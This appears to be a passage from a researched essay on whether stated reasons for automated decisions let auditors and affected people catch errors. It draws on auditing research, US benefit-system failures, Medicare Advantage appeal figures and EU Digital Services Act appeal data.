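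This advantage disappears if the company may be lying, because the auditor then has to verify the explanations. For one type of explanation, the number of checks needed grows with 1/*ε*², compared with 1/*ε* for testing directly without explanations, where *ε* is the share of pairs that would reveal the problem. If *ε* is 1%, that is roughly 10,000 checks compared with 100, so a suspicious auditor would do better to test directly.

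The company may also give false answers to the tests themselves. If it answers every query with a different model from the one it uses on customers, an auditor who sees only those answers can't tell. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues that auditors need an independent idea of what honest answers would look like. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes another defence, which is to compare the answers with a trusted outside source. It also considers the danger that one of several auditors is secretly working with the company. This research mostly concerns whether a system treats groups equally, not whether it decides individual cases correctly.

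Tests can mislead even when the company is honest. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that auditors get biased results if their test cases don't resemble the data the system handles. It proposes that the company and the auditor work together, which solves this problem but requires more trust in the company. Auditors can also pose as ordinary customers, as Chen and colleagues did when they used 43 Uber accounts to study surge pricing.

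### Records and penalties

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward is an independent auditor with more access to the model, and perhaps to its training data. Access to records has already exposed faults that stated reasons did not, as with the Child Benefit suspensions and the census question.

An examiner with the code and data can find out whether a company has tampered with its explanation software. But Bordt and colleagues argue that if several reasonable methods give different reasons, even full access can't show which is correct. Trade secrets are another obstacle, although after the CJEU's ruling in CK's case a company can't use them to keep material from the court or data protection authority. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) addresses the open question of how much access is enough.

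Fines for false reasons could make lying unprofitable, but only if someone can prove the lie. If a false reason saves a lender €1 million and there is a 4% chance that someone exposes it, the fine would have to exceed €25 million to deter the lender. If auditors with access to the lender's records raised that chance to 50%, a fine of just over €2 million would be enough. Fines would do little about honest mistakes, or about a lender that picks the most convenient of several true explanations.

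### Proof that an explanation came from the model

Cryptography could let a company prove that its explanation came from a particular model without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for a version of LIME. A bank using it first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. Nobody can read the model from the commitment, but the bank can't later swap the model without anyone noticing. For each applicant, the bank then sends the decision, the explanation and a proof that it calculated both with the committed model.

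The system also limits the bank's choice of explanations. Otherwise, a bank could keep redrawing the random cases that LIME generates until it got a set that made the bank look good. To prevent this, the applicant's side supplies part of the random number that determines these cases, and the bank can fix the other settings in advance.

In tests on three standard datasets, generating a proof for ordinary LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. A version that can give more meaningful explanations needed nearly five minutes. The models were very small (neural networks with two layers of 16 units and forests with five or six trees), so these times are weak evidence of how long the process would take for large language models.

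A valid proof can still accompany a misleading explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't stop a company from training a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. They suggest adding a proof of how the company trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops such proofs for XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes a related method that lets someone with little computing power check a company's claims about which training data mattered. The checker still has to retrain some models, but the number doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

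None of these proofs would help the woman who earns £240 but whose file lists her income as £2,400. The agency could validly prove that its model had correctly processed the income in the file.

### What reasons add when a reviewer has access

A reviewer who has the data and can test the system doesn't need letters to learn how it behaves. Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts check an AI system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, rather than try to explain those predictions afterwards. But letters can still give the reviewer specific claims to test.

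Suppose an auditor has 5,000 of the lender's decisions, and the refusal letters cite an income under €1,500. The auditor sorts the decisions by income, which takes a minute, and finds that 60 accepted applicants earned less than that. The auditor now knows that the lender gave refused applicants a false or incomplete reason, and can ask what set the 60 apart. Without the letters, the auditor would have learned only that some people on low incomes get loans.

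An auditor can also use the letters to detect that the lender has supplied a different model for testing. If the model accepts Anna's file although the lender refused her by letter, the lender has to explain the difference. It may have updated the model since then, but its records should show when.

Letters also reach people who know things the auditor doesn't, such as their own income. They help least when nobody suspects the defect. For example, a letter saying that a family had left the UK would not have pointed the National Audit Office to the land border.

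## Whether affected people can use reasons to challenge a decision

A rejected borrower has the lender's letter, what she knows about her own life, and any way to appeal that the lender or the law gives her. She can't sort 5,000 of the lender's decisions by income or rerun its model with one fact changed.

### Contesting and complying

Contestation means challenging a decision through a channel that can change it. People contest a refusal when they think it was wrong and want it reversed. They can instead comply, which means accepting the refusal and changing their circumstances so that the next decision is favorable. Computer scientists call complying "recourse", and Freiesleben and colleagues point out that researchers have studied it far more than contestation.

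Suppose a lender requires an income of £2,000 a month. An applicant earns £2,100, but the lender has recorded £1,800. It refuses her and writes, "If you earned £200 more a month, we would have approved your loan." That is true of the recorded income, but she adds £200 to her real income and concludes that she needs £2,300. She takes on weekend shifts and applies again. If the lender records her income correctly this time, it approves the loan, and she never learns that she qualified the first time.

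If the lender had written, "We recorded your income as £1,800", she would have seen the mistake immediately. "You need £2,000" would also have revealed it, because she knows she earns more than that. The sentence about earning £200 more hides the mistake because it gives only the difference between two figures she can't see.

The facts that help people comply also tend to differ from the facts that help them contest a decision. Someone who wants to comply needs to know about things she can change, such as her savings, but to contest the decision she may need to know about things she can't change, such as her age or race. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, whom a company would have hired if he either had one more year of experience or were white. Software that looks for the smallest change might report only the missing year. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the fact that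 he would have been hired if he were white, even if that isn't the smallest change.

Giving people every counterfactual they might need is impractical. A model might reject a black man and a white woman but accept a white man, so someone looking for discrimination has to test characteristics in combination as well as singly. Three yes-or-no characteristics give 7 combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote would instead let the rejected person ask the model a limited number of her own questions, with a case worker's help. They would limit the number because unlimited questions might let someone reconstruct the model or extract other people's data. Freiesleben and colleagues would likewise let someone whose file contains a wrong value run the model on the correct one.

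People who want a decision changed can also ask for a human to review it. The request alone doesn't tell the reviewer what to look for, and a caseworker who opens the same file will find the same £1,800. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law, raises the same doubt about letting an algorithm do the review, since it might repeat the decision. A complaint is broader still. It can be about a rude official or a six-month delay, and it can end in an apology without changing the refusal.

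### What people say they need

In late 2019, Woodruff and colleagues held workshops in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States, where 60 people discussed hypothetical systems for credit scoring, hiring, policing and stroke diagnosis. One American said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal", and another called the explanation the foundation of an appeal. A third thought an explanation might show someone that she had no reason to appeal. That would save everyone time if the decision was right, but a persuasive explanation could also deter someone with a good case.

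One participant said she would choose the most accurate system even without an explanation, as long as she could appeal the result and discuss it with someone. She doubted that she would understand the explanation anyway.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanations and appeals separately. They showed 267 people a description of how a fictional lender decides on loans. Some descriptions included explanations, some included a human who checks the algorithm's work, and some included a right to appeal. Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and the right to appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer. They found no evidence that the human checker affected either rating.

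The participants had no decision of their own to check, so they might have rated an appeal process just as highly if it never overturned anything. Some did seem to suspect that an appeal might not change anything. Even with a right to appeal, they could give low ratings to their chance of being heard and of influencing the result.

Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that if an algorithm decided against them, people would prefer a quick review by a human in which they could take part. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest. Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) studied social media users contesting moderation decisions and found that none of the appeal designs they tried made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal. In their written appeals, users objected to the decision itself, but also to the platform's goals and to automated moderation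 in general. A better explanation of one decision would do little for users who object to automated moderation itself.

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had let their homes to tourists. Each read a fictional letter in which their own city accused them of illegal letting, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. They then saw an information sheet that described the AI system that had supposedly flagged them and listed the factors that had raised their risk score. Amsterdam had designed such a system but had not put it into use.

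The participants wanted to talk to an official about what the information meant, get help from lawyers and from other people in the same position, and know who was responsible for the decision. The letter gave them little to check. It included the address but not the dates when anyone had allegedly stayed there, and it offered them a chance to explain "this violation", as if the facts were settled. A list of risk factors doesn't make up for the missing details, because an owner who has done nothing wrong may still have every factor on the list.

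All of this research measured what people thought or wanted. Sekwenz and colleagues did measure how often people chose correctly when an AI was wrong, but their participants were reporting strangers' posts and had no decision of their own to appeal.

### Winning an appeal without understanding the refusal

In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied real applications and appeals that did not involve algorithms. They spoke to 29 people near Chennai, India, including 20 villagers seeking land deeds, and to 15 people around Boston, including applicants for subsidised housing, case managers, lawyers and officials.

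One Boston applicant successfully appealed after the housing authority refused her priority status. Asked later why it had refused her, she said, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." Her case manager had understood the refusal and guided her through the appeal. The applicant had been reluctant to appeal because, as an immigrant, she didn't want to "stir up trouble".

Her case suggests that an affected person doesn't have to understand the reasons herself if someone on her side does. Another case manager noticed that housing staff were asking a client for information that the state's rules didn't require. A client who couldn't provide it, such as an undocumented immigrant, might have been refused and concluded that the refusal was correct. The case manager caught the mistake by comparing the demand with the rule, the same kind of check the claimant who lives with her sister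 would need to make.

Many of the obstacles to challenging a decision were unrelated to whether people understood it. Applicants in Boston generally had ten days to answer letters from the housing authority. Villagers near Chennai lost wages when they travelled to government offices, where officials sometimes claimed never to have received their applications. Residents of one village said that a local leader had moved them down the list for housing because they hadn't supported him in an election. Someone who fears such retaliation may recognise a mistake and say nothing. The villagers dealt with this partly by sending letters from several families at once.

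Karusala and colleagues conclude that clear information is necessary but not sufficient, and that much of the work falls to intermediaries such as case managers. *Contestability on the Margins*, Harvard CRCS's summary of the study, suggests that explanations could show people which information they need to rephrase or add context to in an appeal. It also suggests that an algorithm could prompt for more information in close cases before refusing anyone. *Humans in the contestability loop* (2026) describes researchers' work with social counsellors on an interface for intermediaries to understand and contest the output of a welfare fraud detection system.

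### Checking a description you can't see

A claimant usually can't inspect the records or the model behind a decision. Blind people who use AI phone apps to describe their surroundings have a similar problem, because they can't compare the description with the picture. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 25 blind people and one person with low vision about how they check what the apps tell them.

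The users mostly compared an app's description with something they knew independently. An app identified a package as ice pops or ice cream bars, but the person holding it could feel that it was corn on the cob. Another person knew from the fabric that a shirt was the lavender one, although the app called it light blue. A third used an app in a familiar bar and recognised that it was listing brands the bar didn't sell.

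One participant wanted to give relatives a work telephone number for emergencies and had an app read the extension from the office phone. The participant checked the number by dialling it, and reached a school counsellor instead. This was a very good check because it took seconds, didn't depend on the app, and could show whether the answer was right or wrong.

Other checks were less conclusive. Two apps described the same object, one as a clock and the other as a hat, so at least one was wrong, but the person couldn't tell which. People could also doubt a correct description. One teacher doubted an app that reported a vending machine in the staff room, because none of the teacher's previous schools had one there. A colleague confirmed that the machine was there.

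In the most instructive mistake, a work document contained "10/01", meaning 10 January, and the app said the paperwork was due by October 1st. That sounded plausible. If the app had read out the characters "10/01", the listener could have considered both meanings, but interpreting them made the answer smoother and removed that clue. Officials can likewise make a decision harder to check by telling a claimant "You missed the deadline" instead of "We received your form on 10/01".

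Participants disagreed about whether the apps should report how confident they are. One person's app had described a cat as a rattlesnake, and a label such as "10% rattlesnake" would at least have shown that the app had little confidence in that answer. Another objected that the app can only measure its confidence against its own reading of a document, because it has no other access to the original.

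Telling the app about a mistake had mixed results. When the caller reported the wrong extension, the app apologised. When another participant asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photograph was a white cane, the app kept calling it a hiking pole. The telephone call had already revealed the wrong extension, and nothing suggests that the apology made the app more accurate for the next caller.

These interviews can't show how many errors blind users catch, because people can describe only the errors they noticed. The participants had also learned which kinds of output to doubt from using the apps at least once a week, whereas few claimants receive enough refusal letters to learn what to doubt in them.

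### How faults came to light in four public systems

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and where they differed it could accuse someone of fraud and impose a penalty of four times the disputed benefits. Some accusations were false because the system had spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter. For example, a man might earn $13,000 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose his job and claim benefits for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, his earnings would come to $1,000 a week, so he would appear to have been working while he claimed benefits.

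The agency sent suspects a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally provided false information. It often posted the questionnaire to online accounts that people had stopped using after they found work. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud by default. The notice that followed stated that the person's actions showed an intention to mislead, but did not identify the earnings or weeks in dispute, according to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019).

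Claimants and a trade union sued in 2015, the state's auditor criticised the system the following year, and the agency reviewed its old decisions. The agency concluded that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. In total, about 44,000 findings were false.

Stated reasons helped almost no one challenge an accusation in Michigan, mainly because the agency gave hardly any. Honest claimants knew the accusation was false but had nothing specific to disprove. If the agency had written "We believe you earned $1,000 in the week of 3 March", a man who had lost his job in February could have answered with his dismissal letter, and lawyers would have had an early clue to the averaging. Michigan is therefore better evidence of what happens without checkable reasons than of what happens with them. Even with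 good reasons to give, the agency would have needed to send them somewhere other than online accounts that claimants had stopped using.

Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. When many of the budgets fell, the state sent letters that gave the new amount but didn't explain the cut. It refused to release the formula, calling it a trade secret, until a court ordered it to. Experts for the families then found that the state had discarded about two thirds of its records as unusable and built the formula from the rest. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the budget tool was so unreliable that it violated the constitutional right to due process.

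No family could have discovered this problem from a notice, even a detailed one, because it was in the data behind the formula's weights. A faithful explanation might have listed the answers about a disabled man that had lowered his budget, and those answers might all have been correct. However, the lack of reasons helped the families by giving their lawyers a legal argument before they knew what was wrong with the formula. Courts blocked cuts while the notices remained inadequate.

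Nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care disabled people needed until 2016, when the state began using an algorithm to calculate them. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved. She could tell the result was wrong for her, but she didn't know why the system had produced it.

Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation showed that the software mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. The Verge reported in 2018 that the cerebral palsy mistake affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. The lawyers also found a client recorded as having no foot problems because the client's foot had been amputated. The client could have caught that error immediately if the state had printed the answer in a letter. Dobbs might also have noticed if a letter had left cerebral palsy off the list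 of conditions that counted, but someone had to go through the calculation to find out how the software handled the condition.

Houston's school district scored teachers on how their pupils' test results compared with expectations, and it could dismiss those with low scores. Teachers knew their scores and broadly what the scores measured, but a private company calculated them with secret equations and code, and the district didn't check the results. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge concluded that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores and allowed their due process claim to go to trial. The district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

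The Houston case never established how many scores were wrong, since the complaint was that nobody outside the company could find out. Better explanations would not have removed another obstacle. The district had told teachers that it couldn't correct one score without paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores. A teacher could therefore have proved that the file credited her with the wrong pupils and still not had her score corrected.

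In Michigan and Arkansas, affected people could tell from their own lives that something was wrong, but finding the cause took lawsuits and outside scrutiny. The four systems are known because people sued, so they may not be typical. Mistakes that a claimant catches by reading a letter and calling the agency seldom reach court, so court records tend to make reasons look less useful than they are. Court records also omit faulty systems that nobody challenged.

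### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage, and they often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in January 2026 that these insurers decided nearly 53 million approval requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. The insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

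The reversal rate of about 80% applies only to denials that people appealed. At these rates, people appeal 115 of every 1,000 denials, and the insurers reverse 93 and uphold 22. Nobody has looked at the other 885 again, so the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 93 (9.3%), if all 885 were right, to 978 (97.8%), if all 885 were wrong.

The general formula is

share of denials that were wrong = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*

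where *a* is the share that people appeal, *r* is the share of appeals that succeed, and *w* is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Appeal records give *a* and *r*. When *a* is only 11.5%, nearly everything depends on *w*, which the records don't contain.

We would expect *w* to be lower than *r*, because a doctor with limited time will presumably appeal the denials she thinks she can overturn. But *w* could still be high, because some people wouldn't appeal even with a strong case. They may be too ill, not know that they can appeal, or pay for the treatment themselves. Some may have believed the insurer's reason when it was wrong, and we can't distinguish them in appeal records from people who believed a correct reason.

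A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. The doctor may have sent a test result that the insurer hadn't seen, so the denial could have been reasonable based on the original file. An insurer can also uphold a wrong denial, particularly at this stage, when it is reviewing its own decision. Wrongly approved requests don't show up in appeals, because people don't appeal when they get the treatment they asked for.

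To estimate the error rate, reviewers need to examine a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this with 250 denials from 15 large insurers, all issued in one week of June 2019. In a 2022 report, it estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80.7%, although the two figures are from different years and the inspectors reviewed the existing case files, without the new evidence that doctors can submit on appeal.

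None of these figures shows how many denials involved AI. A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, used a program called nH Predict to cut off care for patients who had left hospital. The complaint alleges that the program has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, appeals would have tested only about 2 in every 1,000 denials, too few to establish the program's error rate. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the program to make coverage decisions.

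The inspectors' sample also included denials that the stated reason could have helped someone overturn. Insurers had refused some requests for lack of documents, but the inspectors' reviewers found that the medical records already in the file were sufficient. A patient might have accepted the insurer's reason, but the doctor who sent the records could have checked it quickly.

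## What platform appeals in the EU show about reasons at scale

Online platforms in the EU must give reasons far more often than any insurer or benefits agency. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or restricts someone's post or account must send that person a statement of reasons. Software makes many of these decisions. Users can ask an independent body to review them without going to court.

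A Czech photographer used this system in December 2025, after Facebook removed a picture of a nude. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Facebook's owner, Meta, requires. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin, disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026, according to the centre's *Transparency Report*.

Four articles of the DSA apply to a case like this.

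1. Meta has to send the photographer a statement of reasons (Article 17). The statement must cover what Meta restricted, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which law or which of its own rules the picture broke and why, and how to challenge the decision.
2. The photographer can complain to Meta itself (Article 20).
3. The photographer can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified (Article 21).
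4. Meta has to send a copy of the statement, without personal data, to a public database (Article 24).

The dispute bodies can't impose a settlement, but platforms must deal with them in good faith, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The Commission has run the database since September 2023.

Users can also complain when a platform leaves up a post they have reported. The platform hasn't restricted anyone in those cases, so Article 17 doesn't require a statement of reasons.

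### What the statements contain

*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) describes the most important of the 35 fields in the form for submitting statements to the database. One records the ground for the decision, either a law or the platform's own terms. In another, the platform picks one of 17 categories, of which 14 name a kind of harm, such as scams or violence, and three are catch-alls. Fields for further detail are optional, and earlier research by Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms seldom fill them in. Groesch and colleagues found that nearly half of the platforms they studied gave no meaningful information beyond the required category.

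Kaushal and colleagues estimated that more than 99.8% of statements cite a breach of the platform's own terms rather than a law. These statements can still be specific, because a platform's terms can be very precise. The ground and the category are separate fields, so a platform that removes a fake investment offer can give its own terms as the ground and "scams" as the category. Ranucci and colleagues mistakenly treat the 99.8% as the share of statements in a catch-all category.

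The catch-all category for other breaches of the terms overlaps with more specific categories. Its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, and anything a platform prohibits is also a breach of its terms. A platform can therefore choose the less informative of two true descriptions, much as a bank can choose the reason an applicant is least able to contest. The database also leaves out the post itself, for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't compare the stated reason with what the user wrote.

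*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists ten questions that someone might need answered to understand or challenge a decision, and checks whether the form has a place for each answer. The form has room for full answers to four of them: what material the platform relied on, who or what decided, under which rule, and with what result. It has room for partial answers to two more, and no room for answers to the other four: why the matter was open to doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether someone could work through the decision again, and how to challenge it.

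The public copy of a statement doesn't say how to challenge the decision, but this matters less than it seems because Article 17 requires the platform to tell the user directly. The public copy can therefore differ from the one the user received, so studies of the database can't establish how good the users' copies are.

Brandes also examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms, which a language model graded and Brandes then checked. In 18 of them, nothing in the free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for that. Under a stricter standard, 24 failed. In the one statement that passed, a platform had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that it didn't use, which the developer could check by looking at the code. A seller whose photograph a platform rejected for a "Photo Quality Issue" would have to guess what was wrong with it.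 One platform had filled in the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

The sample is small, 23 of the statements come from a single day, and a national marketplace counts as much as a huge international service. The result therefore isn't an estimate of the share of all statements that lack an explanation. It does fit the earlier studies. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), also reports that inadequate statements of reasons were among the main subjects it investigated in 2025.

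A full statement can make a mistake easy to find, as Brandes showed with an invented record about a clinical trial. The record applied a rule that covered only changes researchers made after the trial had started. It classified a change as covered even though it listed a start date later than the change, so anyone who checks the two dates against the rule will find the mistake. In a second invented record, Brandes rewrote a dissenting vote as agreement, which no reader could have discovered without another source.

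*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their periodic transparency reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the database. Meta may have used two definitions of "fully automated". Even so, someone who relied on the database could wrongly conclude that a person had been involved in every decision. Comparing the two sources exposed the discrepancy, which no single statement would have revealed.

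### Fifty million reversals

By February 2026, users had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). As with the Medicare appeals, the reversal rate isn't the error rate for all decisions.

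It is also weak evidence that the statements of reasons helped. The photographer knew what was in the picture and could have objected without reading Meta's explanation. A user can appeal out of annoyance and still be right.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or send evidence, so users who found a specific mistake apparently had no way to point it out. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The Commission made these commitments binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out.

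If the preliminary finding was right, Meta's earlier reversals came from reviewing the post again, not from anything the user had noticed in the statement. If Meta reverses more decisions once users can explain themselves in the new text box, that would suggest users know things its reviewers miss. The comparison will be rough because Meta may change other parts of its process in the meantime.

### What the dispute bodies found

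Few disputes reach an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe received about 24,000 between April 2025 and March 2026, while users made on average more than 80 million internal complaints a year. Platforms are supposed to tell users about the dispute bodies, but the Centre says they don't do so clearly enough.

The Centre judges whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions for human rights. It disagreed with the platform in 1,714 (59%) of the 2,907 cases where it could review the content.

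| Subject of dispute | Eligible disputes | Content reviewed | Platform overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed posts | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Posts left up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All, including a few pages and groups | 12,400 | 2,907 | 59% |

Most of the reviewed cases concerned posts that a platform had left up, for which Article 17 requires no statement of reasons. The 59% therefore mainly reflects failures to remove posts. For decisions that should have come with a statement, the relevant figures are 52% and 35%.

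The Centre made another 7,378 decisions by default. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre can rule for the user without seeing it. The 1,714 cases in which the Centre found a mistake make up 17% of all cases. Adding the default rulings raises the share that platforms lost to 88%, but a default ruling shows only that the platform didn't cooperate, and its original decision may still have been right.

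The Centre can often review a post that is still online by following a link from the user. Once a platform has removed a post, the Centre usually has to get it from the platform, and about two thirds of its rulings on removed posts were defaults. Independent review is therefore least reliable for people whose posts or accounts a platform has removed.

Suspended users had the least chance of a real review. Hughes (2026), who runs the Centre, reports in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that about two thirds of the eligible disputes from individuals concerned suspensions. The Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but platforms often say they can't find it, or send something of little use, such as the user's profile text. The Centre saw the relevant content in fewer than 3% of eligible suspension disputes. Article 17 requires platforms to state the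 facts behind a suspension, and a platform that can't find the post may struggle to do that.

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells software for managing moderation decisions. Both organisations have an interest in showing that platforms make many mistakes and need outside help.

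The 84.4% also mixes different kinds of outcome. When User Rights did a full legal review, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time. But when it needed restricted content from a platform, it decided 66% of cases on the basis of missing information, almost always in the user's favour. If the 72.1% rate also applies to the other 34%, users would win about 90 out of 100 such cases, but only about 25 of those wins would rest on a finding that the platform was wrong.

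User Rights' early-resolution procedure provides better evidence that users can point out mistakes. User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision before User Rights rules. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. Some may have reversed their decisions to end the dispute, and others may have looked at the post properly for the first time.

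How the bodies are paid could also affect the results. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (2026) reports that users can currently use them for free, while platforms pay the costs whoever wins. It argues that this rewards bodies for handling many cases rather than handling them well. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei write from experience with a working group of online platforms, which would benefit from having fewer cases to pay for.

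Fiala and Husovec's lab experiment, which influenced the law, used a game to imitate content moderation and found that an outside dispute process made platforms' decisions more accurate. But in the game, unlike under the law, rulings were binding and users paid a significant fee that they got back only if they won. Without that fee, users have little reason to hold back weak complaints. Dispute bodies may also attract more users by ruling in their favour, though the Centre's 35% rate for suspensions shows that it doesn't automatically side with the user.

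Some organisations have used the system to look for patterns. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants and other minorities, and the Centre disagreed with the platforms in 84% of the cases it could review. Most of the posts were hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. The rate is high partly because digiQ chose the posts, but the cases point to a weakness in how platforms handle Slovak. To find it, the group needed people who understood the language and could see the posts, but they did not need to read a statement of reasons.

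### Whether platforms comply

The Commission wrote in February 2026 that dispute bodies had overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of cases closed in the first half of 2025, "restoring content and accounts". The bodies can only recommend restoration, so platforms may not have carried it out in every case.

Eder and colleagues report two measures of what happened after disputes reached User Rights. The first is how often the platform ended up treating the content as User Rights thought it should, including cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. The second is how often users got what they wanted.

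| Platform | Outcome matched User Rights' view | User got what they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Nearly 90% | 69% |
| LinkedIn | Not given | 53% |
| Meta's platforms | About 13% | Below 7% |
| All platforms | 64.9% | Not given |

The quality of the statement of reasons can make very little difference to a Meta user who goes to User Rights, because even a user who identifies the mistake and convinces the dispute body will probably not get the decision changed. A TikTok user has a much better chance under the same law. The photographer who got a picture back from Facebook went to a different body and was probably lucky.

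The Centre has no consistent figures on whether platforms follow its rulings. It knows of only a handful of corrections among more than 1,000 decisions on posts that digiQ and two other organisations had reported. In another set of disputes over racist Instagram comments after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, it disagreed with Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed, but several of the comments stayed online.

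Outside researchers carried out the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which the Commission published in November 2026. The study concludes that the system is working but depends on better cooperation. It identifies five problem areas, including the exchange of case information and the implementation of rulings. The Commission has since begun collecting evidence for a wider evaluation of the DSA, as The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports.

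### Testing whether the reasons helped

Platforms have to send a statement of reasons with every restriction, so there is no group of restricted users without reasons to compare with the rest. Article 17 doesn't cover reported posts that a platform left up, but these aren't a fair comparison because organisations such as digiQ selected many of them and submitted them in bulk, whereas suspended users and people with removed posts were mostly defending their own accounts or posts. The gap between 63% and 52% is therefore not evidence about the effect of reasons.

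The dispute bodies' rulings can't settle the question either, because the bodies judge the content rather than the platform's statement. The Centre would uphold a correct removal even if the platform had explained it only with the word "VIDE", and would still overturn a wrong one that came with a detailed, honest explanation.

A platform could run a proper test by randomly sending some users only the category of violation and others the exact rule and the part of the post said to break it. Independent reviewers would judge a random sample of the removals, including those that nobody contested. If detailed reasons help people find mistakes, users who receive them would contest more of the wrong removals and no more of the right ones. If the reasons mainly persuade people, those users would contest fewer of both.
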